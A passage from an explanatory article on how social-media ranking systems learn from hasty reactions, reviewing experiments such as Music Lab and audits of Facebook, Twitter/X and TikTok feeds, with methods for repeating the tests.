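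A system from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does make that allowance. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) explains that fresh data are missing late responses, but the data are stale by the time those responses arrive. It uses the same relation as the timing example, in which the response rate in a short window equals the eventual rate multiplied by the fraction of responses that have arrived by then. The short-window rate alone can't distinguish an ad that few people will respond to from one that people respond to slowly, so the system learns the fraction from purchases that arrive later.

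Those later purchases can be misleading because they come from clicks on many different days. A busy day last week will produce more long delays today even if nobody has become slower to buy. Li and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many purchases each past period should have produced. In a live test on the company's Kwai app, the method raised advertising revenue by 1.9% and purchases and other target actions by 2.1%. The company then applied it to all of the system's traffic.

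Their delay model works with groups of similar clicks, so a feed that used it would need groups that separate long posts from short ones. If the feed divided every post's approvals by the same site-wide fraction, all the scores would rise by the same factor and the hot take would still rank higher.

Another approach is to predict the late response from early behaviour. *DMRL* (2026) distinguishes these methods from corrections to incomplete labels. A feed might learn, for instance, that people who scroll back up to reread a paragraph often approve of the post an hour later. This avoids the wait, but it again makes the ranking depend on what people do in the first few seconds, and it works only if that behaviour predicts the later judgement well.

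All these methods come from advertising, where the late event is usually a purchase or something equally definite. A platform using them on ordinary posts would first have to decide which late event to treat as a sign of approval. Even the best possible correction recovers only what people eventually do, so it doesn't address the problem of haste.

### How an early lead grows

In the timing example, both posts had the same audience. In a real feed, early results affect who sees a post next. Suppose 500 people see each post at noon, and every ten minutes the feed divides 1,000 new viewers between the posts in proportion to the approvals each has collected so far.

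At 12:10 the hot take has 50 approvals and the reasoned post has about 15, so the hot take gets 765 of the next 1,000 viewers. By 1:00 about 4,340 people have seen the hot take and 1,660 have seen the reasoned post. The reasoned post caught up after 42 minutes when the audiences were equal, but here it takes about 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the argument about the street may be over by then. A feed that corrected for late reactions would have sent two-thirds of the viewers at 12:10 to the reasoned post.

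The best experimental evidence that early leads compound is still the Music Lab study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). On the study's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

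They ran the study twice, once with the songs in random order with the counts beside them, and once with the most downloaded songs first. Both times, inequality and unpredictability were greater in the worlds with counts than among the people who chose independently, and both were greater still when the list was sorted by popularity. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result.

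Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that each world had only about 700 visitors, so a few early downloads could matter a great deal. They also report that the two versions ran one after the other and drew different crowds, 36% female in the first and 74% in the second. The sorted list may therefore not explain the whole difference between the two versions' results. A third run, with 2,930 mostly older participants, gave similar results.

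Music Lab updated its counts in real time, so its feedback loop had almost no lag. The researchers did not test a version that updated once a day, so we don't know from the experiment how much a delay would have helped. Music Lab also ranked songs by a public count, whereas a feed like X's mostly ranks posts by predictions for each user. Its results apply best to the parts of a feed that use early popularity directly, such as X's trial of new posts.

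An early lead does not always last. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the true popularity ranking of songs before letting people choose. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold throughout the market. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, in the *American Journal of Sociology*, explains how a better option can recover. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give later people a reason to do the same. The reasoned post in the example above recovers slowly in a similar way, because its approval rate among people who see it is twice as high. But most posts don't have the months that a song can take to reach its audience.

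Popularity can also become concentrated without a fast loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, used records from Amazon and Last.fm to simulate two years of shopping and music listening, with eight recommenders retrained once a month. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few take nearly everything. On the Amazon data, the recommender that concentrated popularity most produced a coefficient of 0.95 when users always followed its recommendations, compared with 0.71 when they ignored them. The effect was much milder on Last.fm, and in both cases concentration grew more slowly over time. The choices were simulated, and the simulated users already favoured popular items when choosing for themselves. Still, slowing a platform's updates to once a month might not prevent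 concentration.

### Objections to the theory

Psychologists who reject the division between fast and slow thinking point out that the features it groups together often occur separately. A chess master can find a strong move at a glance, and someone can brood on an insult for an hour and only get angrier. This objection applies most strongly to Lerman, who infers that fast reactions are unreflective. If fast reactions can be reflective, she has shown only that feeds learn best from reactions that are frequent and uniform. The objection applies less to Kleinberg and colleagues, who chose the labels "system 1" and "system 2" for vividness. Their model draws on economists' work on self-control, which assumes only that people sometimes do what they had planned not to. The timing example is unaffected because it assumes nothing about how people think.

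The objection also matters in practice, because a platform can't identify considered judgement by timing replies. Someone who replies after an hour may have spent most of that hour in a meeting.

Quick reactions can also be right. Lerman herself describes them as often adaptive, though biased in systematic ways. A traffic engineer may see within seconds that a chart in the nine-paragraph post has its axes the wrong way round, and her instant reply is more useful than the slow approval of readers who missed the error. A feed that discounted every fast response would discount hers too. The theory therefore applies only to content where quick reactions go wrong more often, or in a more consistent direction, than slower ones, which will be the case for only some subjects.

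Considered answers have faults too. People may answer a survey about what they want to see in a way that flatters them. Ana might ask for more traffic analysis, then skip it every evening. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the reflective self as the real ones, which is as much a moral choice as a modelling one. Someone who spends half an hour on jokes she would never list among her interests hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Late reactions may also be less independent. Someone who comes back to a post after an hour may find thousands of likes under it, when a person responding within the first minute would have seen few other reactions, and Music Lab shows how much popularity counts can sway people.

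The strongest objection to slowing a feed down is that a fast loop corrects mistakes fast. Ktena and colleagues report that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the advertising models could badly hurt their performance. Suppose the one-liner about the street contains a false accusation and readers start to report it. A feed with a one-minute lag can cut the post's exposure almost at once, while a feed that updates daily may keep showing it until the next morning.

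But reports tend to come later than likes, since a reader has to doubt the claim and perhaps check it. If reports took an hour on average, the fast feed would spend much of that hour promoting the post because of its likes. The slow feed would promote it less but then leave it up for longer. Which feed does less damage depends on how soon errors come to light compared with how long posts stay in circulation. A platform could also act on reports immediately and wait before acting on likes, though organised groups could then quickly suppress posts they disliked.

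## Testing whether hurried choices train a more biased ranking

If quick reactions are a poor guide to what people want, a ranking trained on hurried choices should match what they want less closely than one trained on unhurried choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this for one kind of error, favouring your own group over an out-group. They controlled how rushed people felt in lab experiments, then audited Facebook in the United States and India. They trained each lab ranking once, on a finished set of choices, so those results concern haste and not the speed of a feedback loop.

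### A model of biased clicks

In their model, each post has a value to the user, u, which is what she would get from it by her own considered judgement. A label, g, is 1 if the post comes from the out-group and 0 if it comes from her own group. The platform sees only whether she clicks:

chance of a click = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The bias, b, reduces the apparent value of out-group posts. The central assumption is that b is larger when people choose fast, though slow choices can be biased too. Agan and colleagues base this assumption on psychology experiments in which stereotypes affected snap decisions more than slow ones.

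Suppose a post has a value of 1, so the user clicks on it 73% of the time if it comes from her own group. If her bias against out-group posts is 0.1 when she chooses slowly and 0.4 when she chooses fast (both numbers are invented), she clicks on an equally good out-group post 71% of the time when slow and 65% when fast. A ranker that learns from her fast clicks will rank the out-group post too low.

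As written, the formula works only for posts that people click more than half the time. Below that rate, u is negative, and shrinking it toward zero raises the chance of a click. Most posts in a feed fall below half, as did the films in the experiments. Subtracting the bias from u, instead of multiplying u by it, would fix the formula without changing the argument.

The ranker can then add to the bias, because it predicts from similar posts and similar users. If people hastily skip some out-group posts, it may rank similar posts lower too. It may also use the habits of biased users to rank posts for unbiased ones.

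### Choosing films against the clock

Participants looked through up to 42 films, three at a time, and picked four. Each film came with a real review and a line such as "Amanda A. recommends". The researchers chose names that signalled race and gender and assigned them at random, so a preference for own-group names could not come from the films.

About half the participants had 5 minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a slower clock. The first experiment had 981 participants who roughly matched the US population by race. The second had 753, all white men, to make it simpler to define who belonged to their own group.

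Agan and colleagues then trained two ranking models for each experiment, one on 70% of the rushed participants and the other on 70% of the unrushed. Each was a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included the film's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and recommender. Both models ranked films for the same people, the 30% of participants left out of training.

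| Favouritism towards the participant's own group | Rushed | Not rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 3.1 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Experiment 1, trained ranking | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.5 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Experiment 2, trained ranking | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

The results of Experiment 1 fit the theory. In the paper's regression, a statistical model of the same choices, the unrushed figure is 0.9 points instead of 1.4, but rushed participants still showed more favouritism, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Rushed and unrushed participants chose films recommended by their own group about equally often (19.4% and 19.1%). The gap was wider for rushed participants because they chose films recommended by the out-group less often (16.4%, compared with 18.2%).

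Experiment 2 is harder to interpret. The men showed no clear favouritism in either condition, and what little they showed was contrary to the theory's prediction. Yet the model trained on rushed choices favoured own-group films more than the other model did.

The human result was unclear partly because the experiment had few out-group films. Agan and colleagues counted a film as own-group if its recommender shared the participant's race or gender. For a white man, that left only women with Black or Hispanic names in the out-group, and about 85% of the films he saw counted as own-group.

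Agan and colleagues argue that a ranking could show a bias that the choices did not because a model averages over similar cases, which removes much of the noise that hides a small bias. In a simulation with 500 posts and a small true difference between the groups, the average p-value fell from 0.122 for raw clicks to 0.015 for predicted clicks. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups did not differ.

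Averaging removes the noise from post to post, but the predictions keep any difference between the groups that the noise created. Under the simulation's own assumptions, if the two groups had the same true click rate, the predicted clicks would still show a statistically significant difference in about 70% of samples of 500. The rankings in experiment 2 therefore can't establish that the men were biased, or that rushing made them more so. They do show that a ranker can turn a tiny or accidental difference in clicks into a gap of several places, which matters to whoever is ranked lower.

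The rush was also mild. In experiment 1 the rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average, or about 9 seconds per film. The others took 5.7 minutes, or about 13 seconds per film, although they had 15 minutes available. Ana spent four seconds on her reply to the one-liner, so even the rushed participants took longer than people often do in a feed. The experiment may understate the effect of real haste, or the ticking clock may have affected choices by causing stress, which scrolling in bed does not.

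### Feeding the ranking back to people

In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues tested the next step of the feedback loop with another 757 white men. They rushed all the participants and showed half of them a randomly ordered list. The other half saw a list ordered by the model trained on the rushed choices from experiment 2. The model ranked own-group films about 8 places higher than out-group films, roughly the same advantage it gave to films in the participant's favourite genre.

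With the random list, participants were just under 1 percentage point more likely to choose a film from their own group, which could easily be chance. With the ranked list, the gap was about 4 points. A ranking can therefore lead people to make choices that would make the next ranking more biased if it were trained on them, though nobody trained that next model. Participants with the ranked list also knew that it reflected what the researchers thought they would like most, so they may have trusted the top of it more than they would trust a feed.

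### Rating how automatic an action is

To apply the theory to a real platform, the researchers needed two rankings that learn from actions of differing haste. They chose Facebook's News Feed, which orders posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Reacting to a post seemed likely to take less thought than adding a friend, and they checked this by asking 300 people about both actions. The questions included:

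- whether the decision usually rests on careful consideration, or on a gut reaction;
- how much thought and mental effort it takes;
- how easy it would be to explain afterwards;
- whether the person feels able to resist the urge to do it;
- how many seconds they usually think before acting.

People reported more deliberation about adding a friend on all nine measures the researchers compared. The gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, and their simple average was a modest 0.22. The answers are self-reports about behaviour that people may hardly notice, so they are better for ranking actions against each other than for timing any one of them.

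In December 2022 the team asked 576 adults two of these questions about their use of seven services, including TikTok, Instagram and Twitter. The Twitter actions included scrolling past a tweet, liking it, replying to it, quoting it and following someone. People said they gave much more thought to some actions than to others on the same service. Anyone who knows a feed's weights can compare them with such ratings to see how much of a post's score depends on its most automatic signals.

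### The Facebook audits

Between March and October 2020, interviewers met 662 American Facebook users one at a time on video calls. Each user shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 unsponsored posts in their News Feed. They rated every post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted its position and the poster's apparent race. Users did not know that race was the subject, and none of the 50 asked about the study's purpose guessed it. Then 436 of the users went through 60 suggestions from People You May Know and rated how familiar each person was.

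The researchers also audited 200 users in India, recruited through colleges, and defined groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim. This table shows how many places higher each system ranked someone from the user's own group than someone from the other group when the user's rating was the same. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values that fit the data.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
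|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.8 to 1.6) | −0.24 (−0.7 to 0.2) |
| India | 1.11 (0.3 to 1.9) | 0.15 (−0.5 to 0.8) |

In the American News Feed, posts from friends of the user's own race ranked higher, by about as much as if the user had rated them 1.5 points higher on the seven-point scale. Users' ratings showed almost no preference for either group, so the ranking favoured same-race posts more than users said they wanted.

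The gap is still small in absolute terms. A same-race post was 2.2 percentage points more likely to appear in the first ten, and in India the researchers found no clear difference in the first ten. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), a journal article that shares two authors with the study, overstates the gap when it describes posts by Muslim friends as "much lower in the feed" for Hindu users, since the average difference was one place in 60.

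The contrast between the two systems is clear in the main American results and weaker elsewhere. When Agan and colleagues reweighted their young, highly educated and largely female sample to match the US population, the News Feed figure stayed at 1.19. The figure for People You May Know rose to 0.35, but this estimate is so uncertain that it is also consistent with a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the estimates are too imprecise to show with confidence that the two systems differ.

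### Other explanations for the gap

Even a clear contrast between the systems would not show that haste caused it, because one ranks posts by people the user already knows and the other ranks people the user may never have met. The ratings also differ. Someone can find a suggested friend very familiar without wanting to connect with them, so "equal preference" does not mean the same thing in both columns of the table.

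Users' closeness to the people posting may explain some of the News Feed gap, since Facebook set out in 2018 to favour conversations between friends and family. If people's closest friends tend to be of their own race, this would raise same-race posts in the ranking however carefully people clicked. Agan and colleagues asked 120 users how they knew each poster, and a gap of 1.16 places remained for posts by people outside the user's family. They did not report the same check for close friends.

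The audit also contains little evidence that users' clicks on Facebook were biased, which the theory requires. Interviewers recorded the recent activity of about 100 users, and 60% of the posts these users had reacted to or commented on came from their own group. The researchers compare this with the posts that users most wanted to see, 45% of which came from their own group. But own-group posts also made up 60% of all the posts by people that the main audit recorded, so the users may simply have been reacting to what was there.

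The audit also omits posts that Facebook ranked below sixtieth place or never showed. If News Feed ranked some out-group posts that low or left them out, the audit would have understated the bias.

### How to repeat the test for hot takes

None of these results measures hot takes, but the method carries over, and the weaknesses above suggest some changes to it.

1. **Rate the signals.** Ask a few hundred users how much thought they give to each action that the platform records, using the questions above.
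2. **Find or build two rankings.** A platform can train one model on its most automatic signals and another on its least automatic, then have both rank the same posts. This removes most of the other differences between News Feed and People You May Know. Outsiders usually have to compare systems that already exist, and should choose ones that rank the same kind of thing.
3. **Label the posts.** Have people who cannot see the rankings judge from the text alone whether each post is a hot take. They should also record its age, its length and how close the user is to its author.
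4. **Collect stated preferences.** Ask the same question about every post, and give users time to read it. The Facebook interviews took about an hour, and many users rated some 120 items in that time, so their "considered" ratings may have been fairly hasty themselves.
5. **Compare ranks at equal preference.** For each ranking, fit this equation, adding the details from step 3 as further terms:

places above average = a + (h × hot take) + (c × rating)

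Here "hot take" is 1 for a hot take and 0 for any other post. The value of h is the number of places a hot take gains over another post that the user wanted to see just as much. Audits of political posts on X also compare a ranking with what users say they want.

6. **Test the difference between the rankings.** The theory predicts a larger h for the ranking trained on more automatic signals. Finding a significant h in one ranking and not in the other is not enough, because the two estimates may still be too close to tell apart. A platform that trains its own models should also retrain them on many random subsets of users, to see how often the hasty one comes out worse.

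The Facebook audits indicate roughly how many users and posts such a test would need. With 662 users and almost 29,000 posts, the estimate for News Feed had a margin of error of about 0.4 places. The Indian audit's margin was about twice as large.

### Status of the study

Agan and colleagues released the study as a working paper in February 2023, and the economics catalogue EconPapers still listed no journal version in April 2026. No independent team appears to have repeated the study.

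The researchers have planned a larger rerun of the film experiment. Their registration, Agan (2025), *Automating Automaticity*, has the same title as the paper and describes two experiments with 1,600 white men each. One again gives the rushed group 5 minutes. The other gives them 1 minute, because the researchers do not know how fast people must go before their choices become automatic. Each experiment is large enough to detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points between rushed and unrushed favouritism, the difference the regression found in experiment 1. The registration was last updated in July 2025 and includes no results.

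## Comparing a ranked feed with what its users say they want

Agan and colleagues audited Facebook by comparing its ranking with users' ratings of posts, but they had no unranked feed as a baseline. Auditors can make a stronger comparison by capturing a user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, then asking the user about the posts in both.

Suppose Ana's ranked feed is full of angry posts. She may follow angry people, in which case her chronological feed will be just as angry. If the chronological feed is calmer, the ranking has added angry posts, but she may want them. Perhaps she prefers her friends' angry posts to their other posts and has no way to follow only the angry ones. Asking her whether she wants each post tests this. The audit is evidence of a mismatch between the ranking and her preferences only if the ranking adds angry posts that she says she does not want.

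Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on Twitter in February 2023 and published it two years later as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Their method is a good template for auditing other feeds.

### How to run the audit

1. Recruit people who really use the platform. Milli and colleagues found American adults through a paid-survey site and accepted only those who said they followed 50 or more accounts and used Twitter several times a week. Participants earned $10 for about half an hour and could take part up to four times. From 2,504 sign-ups, the researchers got 1,730 usable responses from 806 people. The rest dropped out, ran into software errors or failed attention checks.
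2. Capture both feeds at once. A browser extension read the top of the ranked feed while an overlay hid it from the user. At the same time, the researchers asked Twitter's servers for the latest posts from the accounts the user followed. They surveyed users about the first ten posts from each feed and left out advertisements. On average, about two of the ten posts appeared in both.
3. Ask about every post without revealing which feed it came from. Users saw the posts in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it, choosing "yes", "indifferent" or "no".
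4. Calculate the amplification. For each question, take the user's average answer for the ranked feed and subtract the average for the chronological feed. Then average these differences across users, counting each person once however often they took part.
5. Correct for whom the user follows. The chronological feed does part of this job, but a ranked feed also brings in strangers, so the audit should report posts by strangers separately.

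The last step can change what a designer should do. Suppose two of the ten posts in Ana's chronological feed are angry, and four of the ten in her ranked feed are. Five of the ranked posts come from accounts she follows, and one of those is angry. The other five come from strangers, and three of those are angry. Among accounts she follows, one post in five is angry in either feed, so all the extra anger comes from strangers. Changing how the platform finds strangers' posts would then help more than changing how it orders posts from accounts she follows.

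In the Twitter audit, 57% of the ranked posts and 69% of the chronological ones were written by accounts the user followed. The chronological figure is below 100% presumably because followed accounts also repost strangers' posts. The main results combine posts by accounts users followed with posts by accounts they didn't, so they show the effect of which posts Twitter selected as well as how it ordered them.

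### What Twitter's ranking added

The table gives the main results. Emotions are rated from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and users' preferences from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The last column divides the amplification by the standard deviation, a measure of how much users' chronological averages varied, so that readers can compare effects on different scales.

| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Effect in standard deviations |
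|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Anger readers felt, all posts | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Posts hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Users wanted such posts, all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Users wanted such posts, political posts | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking clearly favoured anger and hostility, but the raw differences are modest, with about three more hostile posts in every hundred. The effects look larger in standard deviations because averages over ten posts varied little between users.

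The ranked feed made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back. The ranked posts also made readers feel worse about their political out-group, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own side.

Overall, Twitter users wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the unranked ones, so the audit does not show that people would be happier without ranking. But they wanted the political posts Twitter chose less than those they would have seen without ranking. Even so, they said they wanted the ranked political posts far more often than they said they did not. The common summary that users "did not prefer" these posts is right, but it would be wrong to say that they disliked them.

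The results held up when the language model GPT-4, rather than users, labelled the posts, and when the researchers counted only the first five posts in each feed. The researchers had registered 26 outcomes in advance, and every significant result remained significant after a correction for running so many tests. The sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and answering so many questions may have tired participants.

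### What the chronological feed does to the comparison

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, many of which are news outlets. *The New York Times* appeared 529 times in the chronological feeds Milli and colleagues collected and only 135 times in the ranked ones. Posts in the chronological feeds also contained almost four times as many links. The ranked feed may therefore be angrier partly because it has fewer headlines, which are often written in a neutral tone. An auditor could check this with a third feed of random posts from the past day, with at most one from each account the user follows.

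The ranked posts were also older, with a median age of about 15 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the chronological posts. In the earlier timing example, the reasoned post's approvals took an hour on average, so nearly all of them would have arrived within 15 hours. Most of the posts at the top of Twitter's feed were therefore old enough to have collected slow reactions as well as quick ones.

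That doesn't rule out an advantage for quick reactions, because a post that did badly in its first hour might have disappeared from feeds before the audit captured it. To check, an auditor would have to capture the same users' feeds every hour and record which posts drop out. The Twitter data are public, so anyone can at least test whether the gap in anger remains among posts of similar age.

Some of what the audit measured may have had nothing to do with users' reactions. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8% of all posts shown. The next most common account, the US president's, appeared 295 times. The technology newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's posts, which he denied. An audit of this kind can't show whether the company deliberately boosted an account or the ranking system learned to favor it.

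In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data by account. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed. Musk reached 94 of them in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Ranking increased the number of people who saw right-leaning accounts and reduced the number who saw left-leaning ones, whichever party the viewers supported.

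Efstratiou and colleagues then examined how accounts that gained viewers differed from those that lost them, using 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. Accounts gained viewers if they posted more "agitating" content, which stirs up controversy or conflict. They lost viewers if they posted more about politics or included more links. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying Twitter gained the most. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage, but left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage compared with neutral ones, so the adjustment explained only part of the political difference.

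"Agitating" is closer to "hot take" than "angry" is, because it describes the reaction a post invites, but a carefully documented exposé can also cause plenty of conflict without being a hot take. The labels were also rough. An AI model assigned them from the text alone, and its agreement with one researcher's labels on 200 posts was 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The analysis is correlational, so it does not show that an account would have gained viewers by becoming more agitating.

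### Ranking by what users asked for

Milli and colleagues also built each user a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 posts each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

But the new feed became less hostile almost entirely by leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, and less partisan by leaving out posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common. If Ana's feed worked this way, she would see fewer insults aimed at people like her but about as many aimed at people she dislikes. The new feed also didn't differ detectably from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

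Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, where the ranking favoured people's own race or religion more than their own ratings did. On Twitter, the stated preferences favoured people's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, not just a hasty bias. If they are right, giving people more time to think will not necessarily make them want to hear from the other side.

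The trial was small. Users had only about 18 different posts to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been more of them. On average, users said "yes" to at least half the posts, so the new ranking mostly removed posts they didn't want and left many of the rest tied.

In another version, the researchers broke those ties by putting posts without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side than the existing feeds did. It also satisfied stated preferences just as well, because it only reordered posts that users had rated equally. A platform that asks a yes-or-no question can therefore often pursue a second goal without overriding anyone's answer.

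### Comparing posts with people's values

People may rate 20 posts in half an hour without thinking hard about any of them. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured users' personal values, which are more lasting than such ratings. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. The researchers chose the sample to match the country by ethnicity, gender and party.

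A browser extension collected each user's ranked feed and "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed. They excluded posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so the method corrects for follows better than the 2023 audit did. But it would miss the one-liner in Ana's feed, because she doesn't follow its author.

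Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the order in which a user ranks the 19 values and the order in which X promotes them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for the posts users liked, reposted and replied to.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
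|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. From those accounts' posts, X's ranking tended to select the ones that matched users' values less well. It promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

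These correlations are weak. With only 19 values to rank, a single user could easily get −0.229 by chance, so the figures describe groups, and Ana can't use them to judge whether her own feed suits her. In a replication, Epstein and colleagues found correlations of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Together, the two studies indicate a mismatch for Democrats and almost no relationship for Republicans.

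Users had not noticed the mismatch. When the researchers asked them which values X promoted, their answers correlated slightly positively with their own values in both parties. A platform that only asked users whether their feed reflects their values would therefore have missed the mismatch.

Values are also an indirect guide to what people want to read, since someone who cares deeply about peace may want to see news of a war. But there is other evidence of a gap. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people re-ranked their feeds by values they chose, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one.

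### Do replies drive the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain how people's reactions lead to a mismatch between the feed and what users say they want. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. If the ranker treats a reply as a sign of interest, it will show them more posts to argue with, and they will reply to those too.

Replies made up 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded, but they could still have had a large influence. The audit did not measure how much X weighted replies, so the paper relies on the code from 2023, in which a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. If those weights still applied in 2024, replies would have made up between half and two-thirds of the weighted total, depending on how many of the other actions were reposts.

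Of the audits described here, this one comes closest to showing a reaction loop. It measures what people value, what they react to and what the ranking promotes. Replies fit people's values least of all the reactions, and X is known to have weighted them heavily. But the study did not observe anyone replying to a post and then being shown more like it, and several features of its design leave the cause uncertain.

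- The researchers recorded reactions during the 24 hours after they captured the feeds, so those replies could not have shaped the feeds they measured. The argument assumes that people had been replying in the same way before.
- The data on individual reactions cover 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those actions, the findings about replies rest on about 65 replies.
- The cause could run the other way. People can reply only to posts they see, so a feed that shows them more posts at odds with their values will also get more replies to such posts.
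- A ranking that promoted tradition and rule-following to everyone would suit Republicans better than Democrats even if it ignored replies entirely.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford's article about the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), is less careful. It says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in the study, likes and reposts matched people's values in both parties, and only Democrats' replies went against their values. The article also says feeds "quickly" grow misaligned, although the study did not follow anyone's feed over time.

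The most direct support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who told followers in August 2026 that angry replies had caused people to see more such posts, as 404 Media reported. He said that X had since given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, and X's August code adds 15 points when two people follow each other, which makes a reply count four times as much, not 15 times. Still, he could have seen the results of internal tests that outsiders cannot run.

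X could find out whether the weight it gives replies contributes to the mismatch by lowering that weight for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. Experiments that compare entire feeds can show what the ranking does to people, but not which signal is responsible. For example, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave X users a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks.

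### What scripted accounts can add

Outsiders can't change X's weights, but they can control what an account does. In a scripted-account audit, also called a sock-puppet audit, software operates accounts that follow fixed rules, such as liking every video about cooking. The accounts start without a history, so the researchers know every action the platform could have learned from. They can give two accounts the same history except for one action and test that action's effect, which studies of real users rarely allow.

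A scripted account has no considered judgement, though, so it can't show whether a feed gives people what they want. It may also behave unlike any real person. Efstratiou and colleagues also note the criticism that the recommendations a script receives reflect what the system has learned from real users. If a new account gets a stream of angry posts, that may be because people with similar histories chose to watch them. One remedy is to pair two accounts, one that copies a real user's behaviour and one that follows the platform's recommendations at random.

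Results from scripted accounts also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years and got significantly different results. Small changes to the script, such as slightly different topics or more frequent likes, could also alter what the audit found. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' deliberate actions. Anyone running such an audit should request the accounts' data and check that the platform recorded what the script did.

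### How quickly a feed adapts

Scripted accounts are well suited to measuring how fast a feed responds. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave accounts an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model read each video's description and hashtags, and if the video matched the interest, the account rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. The researchers then used a statistical test to find when matching videos became more common.

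| Account's interest | Average videos before the feed changed | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

At 20 seconds a video, the averages for gaming and food come to about 22 and 47 minutes of viewing, or somewhat longer with rewatching. A new user could therefore reshape a TikTok feed in one sitting.

These figures don't measure the lag between a reaction and its effect. An account may watch dozens of videos before finding enough gaming videos to react to, and TikTok may then respond to its reactions within seconds. Measuring the lag would take a timed comparison with idle accounts, like the one suggested earlier for X. Baumann and colleagues also had the accounts rewatch, like and follow all at once, so their results can't show which of the three signals TikTok acted on.

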